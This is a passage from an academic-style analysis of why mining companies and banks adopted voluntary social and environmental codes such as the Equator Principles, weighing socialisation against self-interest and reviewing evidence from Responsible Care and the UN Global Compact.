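Noranda, Placer Dome and Barrick had the same home country and faced broadly similar pressures, but Barrick moved much later. It published its first social responsibility report in 2002 and left the new industry council the same year because its managers thought the other members were going too far, too quickly. Its policy at the time was mainly to limit its liabilities. It made a serious effort only in the mid-2000s, after senior management changed. Dashwood judges that Noranda and Placer Dome had stopped disputing the norm by the late 1990s, even if their conduct still fell short of it, and that Barrick reached the same point about a decade later.

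Dashwood attributes the gap mostly to senior managers and company culture. Mining companies tend to promote engineers, who like problems with technical solutions and often found the public's objections irrational. At Noranda and Placer Dome, engineers led the change and could present it to other engineers in the familiar terms of risk management. Barrick was also smaller in the early 2000s than it later became and attracted less attention, which explains some of its delay.

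Dashwood (2012) argues in *CSR norms and organizational learning in the mining sector* that self-interest is necessary but not sufficient to explain why mining companies adopted these policies. An explanation must also show how managers learned what society now expected and came to accept it. The contrast with Barrick supports this, since outside pressure alone should have moved all three companies at about the same time. But three companies are a very small sample. The explanation also implies that norms may not last, because if a new chief executive could bring Barrick into line, a later one could presumably reverse the change.

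Norms accepted at headquarters may also fail to spread through the rest of the firm. Dashwood cites research by Gunningham and Sinclair on a large mining company in Australia whose senior managers were committed to a common safety system. Individual mines applied it very unevenly, depending partly on whether workers and middle managers trusted the people who had designed it. Banks have a similar problem. A BankTrack interviewee described the dilemma of a project officer who has to meet the code's requirements but also needs to get the deal signed.

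The two industries were not independent. Dashwood notes that the IFC's Performance Standards were in effect compulsory for any mining company that wanted finance for a project in a developing country. The owners of our copper mine would have had to follow the standards whether or not they had been persuaded of their merit. Some of what looks like mining companies learning from each other may therefore have been companies accepting their lenders' terms.

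### From target to advocate

Deitelhoff and Wolf (2013), in *Business and human rights*, argue that companies can move from violating a norm to committing themselves to it and then promoting it to others. This goes further than the usual account, in which companies yield to pressure from campaigners. They describe the process as a second wave of human rights socialisation, following a first wave aimed at governments. The second wave is aimed at companies, partly in the hope that they will improve conditions in countries whose governments cannot or will not protect people's rights.

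Their chapter belongs to research that divides a government's path to respecting human rights into five steps. The government first represses its critics, then denies that the norm applies to it. Under pressure, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a prisoner or signing a declaration. Later it accepts the norm as valid and refers to it when explaining its own conduct, a step researchers call "prescriptive status". Finally, it behaves consistently with the norm. A company takes a sixth step if it then campaigns for the norm.

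The tactical concession matters most because it can trap whoever makes it. Dashwood describes how this might work in a mining company. To quiet critics, its managers publish an environmental policy they don't much believe in, and the critics can then quote it back at them. To defend the company, the managers have to argue about whether it has followed the policy, and after enough arguments some of them come to think the policy is right. Once the company has written the policy into job descriptions and operating procedures, the practice can continue even if those managers leave.

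ABN Amro's history fits these steps fairly well. Herman Mulder made a concession over the Freeport mine, and a published policy followed. Five years after the concession, he was helping to bring the bank's competitors together to write a common code. Citigroup went from boycott target to host of a drafting workshop in less than three years, while the campaign against it continued.

The step from compliance to advocacy is also where firms differ most from governments. A company that has tightened its own rules bears costs that its rivals avoid, so it has a commercial reason to want the rules applied to everyone. ABN Amro had that reason after it lost the Venezuelan loan. Mulder may well have believed in the standards by then, but he would have had reason to promote them even if he hadn't.

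Companies may also promote a weak norm to avoid a strong one. In the 1970s, when developing countries wanted binding international rules for multinational companies, the International Chamber of Commerce promoted voluntary guidelines. The OECD adopted voluntary guidelines of its own in 1976. The content of the norm a firm promotes is therefore better evidence of its motives than the promotion itself. The banks that drafted the Equator Principles asked more of their clients than many rivals did, but they left out compliance checks that would have constrained the banks themselves.

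### Where firms are unlike states

A government needs its citizens and, to a lesser degree, other governments to accept it, and it cannot replace either group. A bank answers to owners, customers and regulators, who may disagree with one another or have no view on dams. Pressure for legitimacy therefore works on some banks but not others. Citigroup and ABN Amro had millions of household customers whom campaigners could approach. The two investment banks that campaigners accused over the Three Gorges dam made no concessions.

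Firms can also avoid a norm more easily than states can. A state that dislikes a norm still has to govern its territory, but a bank can sell its share of a loan, give up project finance or lend to the mining company for general purposes, which the code does not cover. Mining companies are more like states, because they have to dig where the ore is and local people can block the road. This may be why some mining executives took local opinion seriously before any lender told them to, and it is a reason to be careful about applying the mining results to banks.

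The most obvious difference from states is that firms can be bought. Barrick bought Placer Dome in 2006, four years after walking out of the council whose aims Placer Dome had championed. In 2007 a consortium led by the Royal Bank of Scotland bought ABN Amro and broke it up. Neither purchase necessarily destroyed what the acquired company had learned. Barrick was trying to make practice more uniform across its growing number of mines, and the Royal Bank of Scotland was itself a founding signatory of the Equator Principles. But a new owner can abolish a department or rewrite a policy much more easily than a new government can repeal a statute that voters have got used to.

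Some mechanisms of the life cycle survive these differences better than others. Professional routine probably survives best, because much of it sits outside any single bank, in law firms, consultancies and standard contract terms, and so remains in place if one signatory is taken over. Conformity survives too, because syndicates force competitors to work together repeatedly, though it is hard to tell a bank's wish to fit in from its wish for a share of the loan. I expect esteem to be the weakest motive, because it acts on individual bankers, whom the bank's owners can overrule or replace. Legitimacy can even work against the code. If the politicians or customers a bank cares about begin to object to the code, the bank's concern for their approval gives it a reason to leave.

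Signing the code does not show whether a bank has been socialised or is acting out of self-interest. Interviews help only a little, because both kinds of banker have reason to describe the code as the right thing to do. The two explanations predict different behaviour when following the code brings no reward. If socialisation has worked, a signatory should apply similar checks to a damaging project just below the US$10 million threshold, or to a loan it makes alone with no campaigners watching. If it leaves the association, it should keep most of its procedures and feel obliged to explain why it left. A bank that left without explanation and then financed projects it had previously refused would be strong evidence against the socialisation view.

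The pattern of adoption could also count against the socialisation account. If firms are socialised into norms, banks that often lend alongside signatories should be more likely to join than similar banks that do not, even where they have few retail customers to lose and little project-finance business to protect. If that difference disappears after controlling for size, customers and line of business, the apparent cascade was probably a number of similar firms responding to the same incentives at different times.

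## The case that firms join when membership pays

On the rival account, a bank signs the Equator Principles when it expects to gain more than it spends, without needing to be persuaded that the code is right. Many banks may sign within a few years because they face similar clients and critics, or because each signature makes the next one more profitable. Amalric (2005), in *The Equator Principles: A Step Towards Sustainability?*, worked out a detailed version of this account less than two years after the launch. Amalric assumed that banks signed to raise the value of the firm and asked what benefits signing could bring them.

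*What about psychological actors*, a behavioural analysis of why banks adopt the Equator Principles, calls it "perplexing" that a profit-maximising lender would join, since the code imposes costs on the borrower that make the loan harder to repay.

### What a signature costs

Amalric lists five costs to the bank and rates each one. Categorising each project is a low cost. Checking the client's assessment, monitoring the project after lending and dealing with a borrower that breaks its promises are medium costs. Giving up a profitable loan because the client will not comply is a high cost. The client bears more of the burden than the bank does.

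*Banking on the equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) compared signatories with other project lenders. According to *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, 2019), that study found that hiring specialists and carrying out the checks on a project took up only a tiny fraction of the advisory fee. The main cost of joining is therefore the income a bank loses when it refuses a loan. That cost is low for a bank that expects to approve nearly every project, perhaps after asking for changes, but high for one whose regular clients build dams that could not pass.

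Signing also attracts scrutiny, and a bank that has signed is easier to accuse of breaking its word than one that never promised anything. Chris Tonkin of the Australian bank ANZ told Gaskin, in *A question of principles*, that banks sign knowing their projects "will be subject to intense analysis".

### What the bank gets in return

Some of the benefits come from carrying out the checks and others from signing the code. Only the benefits of signing can explain why a bank signs instead of adopting the same procedures on its own.

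Avoiding losses is mostly a benefit of the first kind. The Equator Principles website promises signatories better-informed loan decisions, lower credit risk and fewer project delays. This is plausible for project finance, but for a long time there was little evidence for it. *Evaluating the Business Case for ESRM in Financial Institutions* (2016), a study written for the IFC on environmental and social risk management, stated that nobody had yet made a firm business case for it. The statement is somewhat more credible because the IFC promotes this kind of risk management.

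One of Amalric's three hypotheses offers a reason banks might want to organise these checks jointly. Screening a mine thoroughly is expensive, and it would be wasteful for all fourteen banks in a syndicate to do it separately. When the World Bank Group lent to a project, it screened the project by its own rules, and the commercial lenders could rely on that work. By 2003 campaigners and official reviews were pressing the Group to withdraw from large dams and mines. If it had withdrawn, the banks would have had to pay for the screening themselves, and the code let them pass most of the bill to their clients.

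Amalric argues that clients could not easily avoid the banks that had signed the Principles. Owners of sound projects had no reason to do so, so anyone who did would look as if they had something to hide. A bank that had not signed would therefore receive worse applications than average. If it screened them carefully, it would spend money screening projects it could not finance, and it might eventually find it cheaper to sign.

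The timing weakens this hypothesis. The World Bank had already sharply cut its lending for large infrastructure in the early 1990s, so Amalric has to assume that the banks were reacting to further cuts they expected. Amalric also concedes that the hypothesis doesn't explain why the banks set up no joint body to supervise the screening if they all wanted it to work.

Protection from campaigns fits the timing better. Amalric expresses the bank's choice as a formula. The bank chooses a level of screening, s, that maximises

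R(s) = N(s) × π − p(s) × c − q(s)

Here N is the number of projects the bank finances, π is the average revenue per project, p is the probability of a campaign against the bank, c is the bank's loss if a campaign occurs, and q is the cost of screening. Stricter screening reduces the number of projects and the probability of a campaign. The bank gains from tightening its screening until the resulting fall in expected campaign losses no longer covers the lost revenue and added screening cost.

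Suppose a bank with many branches finances 40 projects a year and earns US$5 million on each. Each year it faces a 10% chance of a campaign that would cost US$300 million, an expected loss of US$30 million. Applying the code would cost US$4 million in staff and checks, lose the bank two projects together worth US$10 million, and cut the chance of a campaign to 2%. The expected loss would fall to US$6 million. The bank would save US$24 million at a cost of US$14 million, so it should sign even if no other bank does.

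A campaign would cost a bank with the same project business but no branches only US$30 million. Adopting the code would save this bank US$2.4 million but cost it US$14 million, leaving it US$11.6 million worse off. More protests would not change that unless they raised the campaign's cost to the bank.

For the bank with branches, the largest cost is the US$10 million it loses on refused projects. It loses this money mainly because rivals will finance what it turns down, as happened to ABN Amro in Venezuela. If rivals applied the same rules, more clients would have to improve their projects and fewer could take their business elsewhere. Amalric therefore also suggests that the exposed banks created the code to compete on equal terms with less exposed banks, which made them unlikely allies of the campaigners. The founders fit this description fairly well, since all except WestLB had large retail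 businesses. But most of the fifteen institutions that joined over the following year had similar characteristics, so the comparison does not show that exposure distinguished the founders.

The less exposed banks did not have that reason to join, but loan syndication gave them another. The ten founders held roughly 30% of the market, so a loan that broke their rules was harder to place with other banks. In June 2003 the law firm Norton Rose advised banks that arrange loans to consider how willing other lenders would be to fund projects that did not comply. Another lawyer, William Thomas, thought there would always be business for banks outside the code, and BankTrack reported a rumour that some of these banks were advertising their lack of standards. Both views could be right, because it is easier to fund a small loan without the signatories than a US$1.4 billion one. Once an arranger already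 writes the code's conditions into most of its loans, signing adds little to its costs and earns it some public credit.

Signatories also have a reason to recruit their partners. *Self-Regulation in Collaborative Environments* (Bos, Contreras and Kleimeier, 2016) points out that when a signatory and a non-signatory arrange a loan together, the signatory has to do the environmental checks while its partner shares the benefit. If the partner joined, the two could divide the work. The partner also learns the procedures by working on the loan. Contreras and colleagues give the example of China Development Bank, which began briefings on the Equator Principles after working more with Barclays.

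The two papers also suggest that banks sign to keep governments from passing stricter laws. A law would impose the same duties on every bank, whereas banks can weigh the costs of a voluntary code before joining and revise it later. But Contreras and colleagues note that international regulation would require many countries to agree on standards, disclosure and sanctions. That difficulty makes regulation unattractive to banks, but also unlikely. If the code did prevent a law, banks that had never signed would benefit just as much. Forestalling regulation could have motivated the founders, who needed each other for the code to exist, but it gives later banks little reason to join.

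Amalric's remaining hypothesis is that the banks wanted a say in the debate over whether large dams and mines help poor countries. Eleven signatories wrote to the president of the World Bank about a review of its lending to oil, gas and mining. They called themselves "important stakeholders" because they had adopted the Bank's rules. They accepted the proposals on project design but opposed making good government a precondition for investment, and they expressed concern about "prior informed consent". The code could serve this purpose even if no bank applied it. The letter shows that the banks used the code this way once they had it, but that is not quite evidence that they wrote it for this purpose. If they hoped to keep consent out of the rules, they failed, since the current version of the code refers to it.

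### What the banks said, and which ones joined

Amalric also classified the public reasons that the first 25 adopters gave. Five of the ten founders mentioned setting a standard for the industry. None of the fifteen later adopters did, and thirteen of them spoke of social responsibility. Only Royal Bank of Canada gave risk management as its reason. Amalric takes the contrast as support for the level-field hypothesis, which holds that the founders wanted to bind their rivals and the rivals got what benefit they could from joining. But the thirteen banks' statements could also be evidence of socialisation, meaning that later joiners had accepted a duty, and press announcements cannot settle which explanation is right.

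Other reports found more commercial motives. *Banking on responsibility*, published in 2005, found that some banks wanted to protect their reputation or market share, while others wanted to create a standard or improve their competitive position. It also found that the code was a small extension of existing credit checks for some banks and a fundamental change for others. Weber and Acheta concluded that banks adopted the code mainly for reputation and risk management.

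The characteristics of the banks that joined are better evidence than their statements. Dam and Scholtens (2008), in *Bankieren met principes*, summarised their comparison of the signatories with just over fifty other institutions active in project finance. The signatories were much larger, with average assets of US$666 billion against US$305 billion, and scored far higher on environmental policy, at 0.73 against 0.15. Their return on equity was 12.6% against 13.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

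This is roughly what the self-interest account predicts. A large bank is better known, and so easier to shame, and it can spread the cost of a specialist team over more loans. A bank that already has an environmental policy has less to change. But norms could also explain the pattern, since large banks employ more of the professionals who might spread them, and a bank may have an environmental policy because its managers believe in it. Nor did being large guarantee that a bank would join. BNP Paribas, one of the big project lenders, was still outside the code in mid-2008.

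Dam and Scholtens also examined how share prices moved when listed banks announced that they were signing. They found no significantly negative reaction, and this held when they varied the method and the number of days covered. They concluded that, in this sense, having principles costs nothing. But project finance is, as they acknowledge, a small part of most banks' business, so even a fairly large effect on it might not show up in the whole bank's share price. The result makes a heavy cost unlikely but does not show that membership paid.

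### Reputation as a club good

A bank that makes its lending more responsible on its own has trouble proving it, because outsiders cannot read its loan agreements and distrust banks' praise of themselves. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash argue in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) that firms join voluntary environmental programmes to solve this problem. Membership gives a firm the programme's good reputation, which it could not get by taking the same measures alone. That reputation is a club good, which members can share without using it up and non-members cannot claim.

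The economist James Buchanan developed the theory of clubs in the 1960s for facilities such as swimming pools, which become unpleasant when too many people use them. A shared reputation does not get crowded in the same way. New members can make it more valuable, because more clients, journalists and officials come to recognise it. But they can also damage it, for example by financing a mine that poisons a river, which leaves the other signatories to explain what signing means.

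Founders therefore face a trade-off in deciding how strict to make the rules. Under strict rules, outsiders can learn more about a firm from its membership, but joining is more expensive, so fewer firms join and fewer outsiders hear of the club. Lenient rules have the opposite effects. The bankers who drafted the Equator Principles faced this choice over smaller projects, and they accepted the US$50 million exemption to attract more members.

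ISO 14001, the environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996, is one of the more lenient clubs. A certified factory must have an environmental policy, set its own targets, train its staff, commit to obeying the law and pass an outside audit, but the standard does not limit how much the factory may pollute. Several hundred thousand sites hold certificates.

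Even so, membership in this lenient club seems to have had real but uneven effects. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that certification improved their compliance with government regulations. They adjusted for the possibility that well-run plants were more likely to certify, though no statistical correction can entirely rule out this explanation. In a later comparison of countries, they found that wider certification was associated with lower sulphur dioxide emissions but not with less water pollution.

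The spread of ISO 14001 also resembles what we would expect from the syndicate argument. *Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) compared 108 countries over seven years and found that firms adopted the standard more where it was already widely used in their country's main export markets. Exporters can respond to what their customers ask for without sharing their environmental values.

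The evidence applies only partly to banks. A factory cannot call itself certified until an outside auditor has approved it, whereas the early signatories of the Principles only had to declare that they followed them. The code's reputation therefore depended on much weaker checks, and members could more easily benefit from it without doing the work.

### Ten firms and their thresholds

If membership becomes more valuable as others join, joining becomes worthwhile for each firm once a certain number of others have joined. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called that number a threshold in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) and defined it as the point where a person's perceived benefits from acting exceed the perceived costs.

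In the earlier calculation, the bank with branches gains from signing even if it is alone, so its threshold is zero. The bank without branches would lose US$11.6 million a year by signing. Suppose that, while it stays out, each bank that joins costs it US$2.5 million a year in loans it would otherwise have shared. Four members would cost it US$10 million, less than it would lose by signing, but five would cost it US$12.5 million, so its threshold is five.

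Now suppose ten firms each join once membership reaches a certain threshold, and their thresholds are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The two firms with a threshold of 0 join immediately. With two members, the firms with thresholds of 1 and 2 join, which makes four. The firm with a threshold of 3 then joins as the fifth member, and both firms with a threshold of 5 follow. That makes seven, so the firms with thresholds of 6 and 7 join. Membership is then nine, and the last firm joins.

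If the firm that needed three members before joining needs five instead, adoption begins as before but stops at four members, because every remaining firm needs at least five. The average threshold rises only from 3.8 to 4.0, yet membership falls from ten to four. An observer who saw only the totals might conclude that firms in the first industry cared about the environment and those in the second did not, although nine of the ten firms have the same threshold in both.

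The example also counts against treating one third as a general tipping point, because adoption in the second industry passes a third and then stops. Adoption continues only if some firm is ready to join at each level of membership, and the percentage of adopters does not show whether one is.

The same reasoning works in reverse. Suppose all ten firms are members, with their original thresholds, and each stays only while the number of *other* members is at least its threshold. If the two zero-threshold firms leave for outside reasons, such as a change of owner, each of the remaining eight has seven fellow members, so the firm that needs nine leaves. The others now have six fellow members each, so the firm that needs seven leaves, followed by the firm that needs six and then the two that need five. The three remaining firms have two fellow members each, so the one that needs three leaves.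 The firms that need two and one then leave in turn, and no members remain.

This collapse assumes that each firm leaves as soon as membership falls below the number it needed to join. If each would tolerate one member fewer, only the firm with a threshold of nine would follow the first two out. If each would tolerate two fewer, none would follow. A bank might well be slower to leave, because it has already trained its staff and because resigning attracts more attention than never having joined. It might also be slower because its staff have come to think the checks are right, as the socialisation account predicts.

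No firm in the example changed its values as adoption rose or fell. A rapid rise in adoption therefore doesn't by itself show whether firms were socialised or calculating. A bank might wait for five members before joining because it is then losing loans, or because its managers are then embarrassed to be outside, and the adoption totals would be the same in either case.

### Where the interest comes from

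Defenders of the socialisation account can reply that much of this arithmetic depends on a cost it doesn't explain. In Amalric's formula, c is the cost of a campaign. Citigroup faced that cost because many customers thought a bank should answer for the forests it helped to clear. If they had thought otherwise, the same campaign would have cost Citigroup almost nothing. Wright likewise links the banks' code to environmental and social norms that were already spreading internationally. On this view, the bank has an interest in its reputation only because other people already hold the norm.

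The reply is right about reputation, but it does not apply equally to every benefit. Farmers who block a road to protect their water can stop a mine from repaying its loan, whatever customers in New York think of mining. A non-signatory that loses its place in syndicates suffers the same loss whether its partners signed from conviction or fear. A norm held by customers is also different from one held by bankers. Customers' norms can explain why a bank faces a penalty for financing a dam they object to, even if the bank is only trying to avoid the penalty. If customers stopped caring, c would fall, and a bank that had signed only to protect its reputation would have no reason to stay.

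## The case that joining changed little, and the evidence on lending

A bank that signs the Equator Principles to protect its reputation needs other people to believe that it follows them. If they cannot tell whether it does, the bank can get credit for signing and go on lending as before. Scholars of organisations call this decoupling, where an organisation formally adopts a rule without changing its practice. On this account, a long list of signatories is poor evidence of how banks lend. Rapid growth in the list may even be a bad sign, since a promise can spread fastest when it requires little of those who make it.

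### Signing without doing the work

A code that nobody checks can attract banks that would stay out of a strict one. In the earlier calculation, applying the code properly costs each of the two banks US$14 million a year in staff, checks and lost loans. But signing, posting a policy online and filing an annual report might cost only US$200,000, and campaigners might be unable to tell which banks do the rest. In that case, the bank with branches would gain US$23.8 million a year by doing only this minimum, compared with US$10 million from full compliance. The bank without branches would be US$11.6 million a year worse off if it complied fully, but it would still have reason to sign, because the minimum would save it US$2.4 million in expected campaign losses for US$200,000.

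King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how a lack of sanctions can undermine an industry's code. Firms with poor records may join to hide among better ones, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also do less than they promised because nobody is watching, which is called moral hazard. A common code can even make laggards harder to spot, because firms that have signed the same text look alike. Without the code, they would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A firm that has an accident can also point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

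This argument is weaker where outsiders can partly see what a bank does. Skipping the work saves either bank US$13.8 million a year. The bank with branches would lose US$300 million in a campaign, so its saving disappears if skipping the work raises the yearly chance of a campaign by 4.6 percentage points. The other bank would lose only US$30 million, so the chance would have to rise by 46 points to cancel its saving. We should therefore expect decoupling mostly among banks that campaigners do not watch or cannot hurt.

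### The chemical industry's code

American chemical companies provide a good test, because they must publish their emissions by law. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded with a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

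The code contained more than a hundred management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, but they chose their own targets, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

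King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Members of the programme numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and because they were large they owned about a third of the plants. The emissions figures came from the US government's Toxic Release Inventory. Adding up pounds would have treated food colouring like phosgene, a chemical weapon, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

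E = Σ (w × e)

Here e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant releases in a year, and w is one divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that releases 10 pounds of arsenic and 50,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol therefore scores 10 for each, for a total of 20.

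They then estimated what a plant of that size, in that branch of the industry and in that year, would normally emit. If the normal score for our plant were 15, it would count as dirtier than its peers. They scored each company by averaging the gaps between actual and normal scores across its plants. This keeps a company from looking dirty merely because it is large or makes a dirty product.

When Responsible Care began, its members polluted more than comparable non-members. They were also larger, more specialised in chemicals and better known to the business students King and Lenox surveyed. Pollution fell by nearly half across the industry over the decade, but only non-members improved faster after the launch than before it.

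The evidence that members improved more slowly than other companies is weaker than the evidence that they did not improve faster. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

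The trade association traces its origins to 1872, and companies that already belonged in 1989 got the code along with their membership, so their dirtier starting point doesn't prove that they joined for the label. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join later. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that membership didn't change conduct than that the code attracted the worst polluters.

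The association later tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an official of Responsible Care responded to the research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, every member had to get that system certified by independent auditors and renew the certificate every three years. This was roughly what the critics had wanted. King writes in the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

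Yet Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. They compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, likewise found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. A likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, so they could confirm that a company set and tracked targets even if those targets were modest.

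Membership itself may have done more for safety than for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before certification, and found that membership reduced accidents. To separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join but should not by itself have affected accidents. The contrast with emissions makes sense because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A code that spreads know-how may be enough when members already have a reason to use it.

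Responsible Care may also have protected the chemical industry's reputation, which was what its founders most wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. If members gained a better reputation while cutting emissions no faster than non-members, the outcome is close to what the decoupling account predicts.

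The United Nations Global Compact, through which companies pledge to respect human rights and the environment, also lacks monitoring and enforcement. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the firm?*, found that members did worse than non-members on the aspects of human rights and environmental performance that are costly to change, but took positive steps on cheaper, more superficial ones. An observer who counted only the visible steps would conclude that the Compact worked. *The effectiveness of United Nations Global Compact (UNGC) participation* (2020), from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, summarises a more favourable study, in which private firms had significantly fewer negative incidents after joining, although the effect depended on the type of ownership.

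### Policies and reviews at the banks

Banks publish nothing comparable to the chemical companies' emissions data. Claims about the Equator Principles also often conflate four outcomes, each of which can happen without the next. A lender to our Peruvian copper mine might have a written policy on moving families off their land. It might have a consultant review the mine against that policy. The review might lead the lender to demand a second lining under the waste dam, or to refuse the loan. And the river might end up cleaner than it would otherwise have been.

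The evidence is best for written policies. Wright's later study, *Global Banks, the Environment, and Human Rights*, draws on bank documents, campaigners' reports and earlier surveys up to the end of 2010. Before the code existed, most of the banks that later signed had less systematic and less specific policies than it requires. Afterwards, many wrote the code into their credit and audit procedures and trained their staff. The Arab African International Bank hired a consultant to check its projects and rewrote its internal policies. A few banks went further than the code. HSBC, for example, promised not to finance forestry companies that logged illegally or operated in World Heritage sites.

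Wright finds that banks often adopted these stricter policies in response to campaigners in their home countries, so the code was not solely responsible for them. Banks also varied widely in how well they implemented the code. In 2005 the law firm Freshfields surveyed the first 28 signatories and sorted them into four groups, from a vanguard of four banks to free-riders that had done little more than announce their adoption online. It did not estimate the number of free-riders. Wright explains the variation partly by how vulnerable each bank was to bad publicity, which fits the calculation above, where only the bank with branches has much to lose from exposure.

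There is less evidence on environmental reviews. Weber and Acheta interviewed people at six signatory banks and one campaign group in 2014 for a report for the UNEP Inquiry and the think tank CIGI. None of the bankers said that adopting the code had changed how their bank assessed projects. Similar checks seem to have been best practice in project finance already. All of the banks had procedures for using the results of environmental reviews in lending decisions. Weber and Acheta concluded that the code mostly regulated what banks were already doing and made it more visible.

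Six banks are a small sample, and an official speaking in 2014 may not have worked at the bank before it signed. The answer is also less damning than it sounds, because if a bank already did the checks, its practice matches its promise, even though joining did not cause the match. Decoupling would mean that a bank signed but did not do the checks, and such a bank would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview. Wright found that many of the early signatories already met many of the code's requirements, so the interviewed banks may be typical of early joiners but not of later ones.

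Weber and Acheta also checked the publications of all 80 signatories against seven criteria drawn from the code's reporting guidelines, such as reporting every year and classifying projects by risk. Although 85% of the signatories met at least four of the criteria, only two met all seven. Fewer than half had reported every year. Larger banks and longer-standing members did better. Reporting is one of the easier promises in the code to keep, so a bank that breaks it gives outsiders little reason to trust it on the harder ones. However, a missing report does not prove that a bank skipped its reviews.

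The same study found that banks had placed 14% of their projects in category A, 23% in B and 29% in C, and had left the remaining third unclassified. These shares conflict with the study's breakdown by sector, in which at least 70% of projects in every group fall into A or B. The overall shares are therefore a poor guide to how strictly banks categorise their projects.

### Loans altered or refused

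The evidence that the code changes particular loans comes from a handful of cases. The clearest is the Orion pulp mill in Uruguay, which Wright describes. An Argentine campaign group, CEDHA, argued that the mill violated the Principles. After intense public pressure, the Dutch bank ING withdrew, reportedly because it felt that the project did not comply. The French bank Calyon, another signatory, argued that its loan was not strictly project finance and so did not have to comply. The code therefore changed at most one of the two banks' decisions.

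Other signatories financed projects with worse records. ABN Amro, ANZ and Standard Chartered all lent to the Rapu-Rapu copper mine in the Philippines, although two waste spills had severely damaged marine life and led to the temporary loss of the mine's operating permit. Banks can also disagree about what the code means. The German banks HVB and Dresdner Bank reportedly reached opposite conclusions about whether one African mining project complied.

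Cases like these cannot show how often the code changes a loan. Wright notes that much of the public information about individual projects comes from BankTrack and its allies, who publicise bad cases more than good ones. Outsiders may never hear that a bank quietly improved a mine, or that the owners of a bad project avoided signatories because they expected a refusal. They may also never hear of a serious problem that a bank chose to overlook, because loan terms are secret.

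There are still reasons to expect modest changes. Banks often join a project after its owners have settled the site, size and technology, and they struggle to enforce the rules once they have lent the money. Sarro (2012), in *Do Lenders Make Effective Regulators?*, compares lenders with governments, international organisations and campaign groups at setting standards, monitoring projects and enforcing compliance. Relying more on legal analysis than on data, Sarro concludes that lenders are fairly well placed to set standards and monitor projects because they know the industry, but badly placed to enforce compliance because they want the project finished.

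Suppose our mining company skips the second lining when the mine is half built. The banks could stop paying out the loan, but a half-built mine produces no copper to repay what they have already lent. The company knows this, so it has little reason to fear the threat. A bank therefore has its best chance to insist on changes before it makes the first payment, though even then a rival may offer to lend on easier terms. The company is more likely to accept cheap conditions, such as a grievance office, than expensive ones, such as a new site for the waste dam.

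Sarro suggests handing some enforcement to an ombudsperson, who would have no loan at stake. Another proposal is to make project companies pay for technical help for the host government's regulators. Both would move decisions away from people who lose money when work stops.

### Harm at the project

There is very little evidence on whether the code has reduced harm. Weber and Acheta concluded that it had no significant effect on the sustainability of projects, but they inferred this from interviews, bank reports and the text of the code, and did not measure conditions at any project. They argued in part that the signatories had added no stricter rules, because the IFC's standards already existed. This overlooks the code's purpose, which was to apply those standards to loans in which the IFC had no part. They also noted that no research had examined the code from the point of view of affected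 communities.

BankTrack partly filled that gap in 2020 by examining 37 projects that signatories had financed in high-risk sectors such as mining and hydropower. It looked for evidence of consultation with local people and of a procedure for handling their complaints. It found no evidence of at least one of these in 24 projects, including 16 where it found evidence of neither. In a closer study of nine projects, communities reported that consultation was unsatisfactory and that they could not obtain redress.

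A complaints procedure may exist even if researchers found no evidence of it, though a farmer is unlikely to use one that a determined researcher cannot find. BankTrack also chose risky sectors, and it campaigns against many of the projects it follows. The larger problem is that neither BankTrack nor Weber and Acheta compared these projects with similar ones outside the code. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether people living near a mine, even if badly treated, are better off than they would have been if other lenders had financed it.

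To measure the difference, researchers would need records of pollution, accidents and resettlement for similar mines with and without signatory lenders. They would also have to account for the possibility that signatories attract better projects. King and Lenox could attempt a similar comparison for chemicals because American plants had to report their emissions in a common format, but no worldwide register collects comparable data on mines and dams.

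### What outsiders can check

Decoupling depends on outsiders not knowing what signatories do in practice, so disclosure matters as much as the rules. The code's main internal safeguard is an independent review of each full signatory every three years. This resembles the certification that Responsible Care adopted, and the chemical industry's results give reason for caution. The banks' reviewers examine a sample of deals, which is a stronger test. But they will catch decoupling only if they check whether the bank's conditions were adequate, as well as whether its files were complete.

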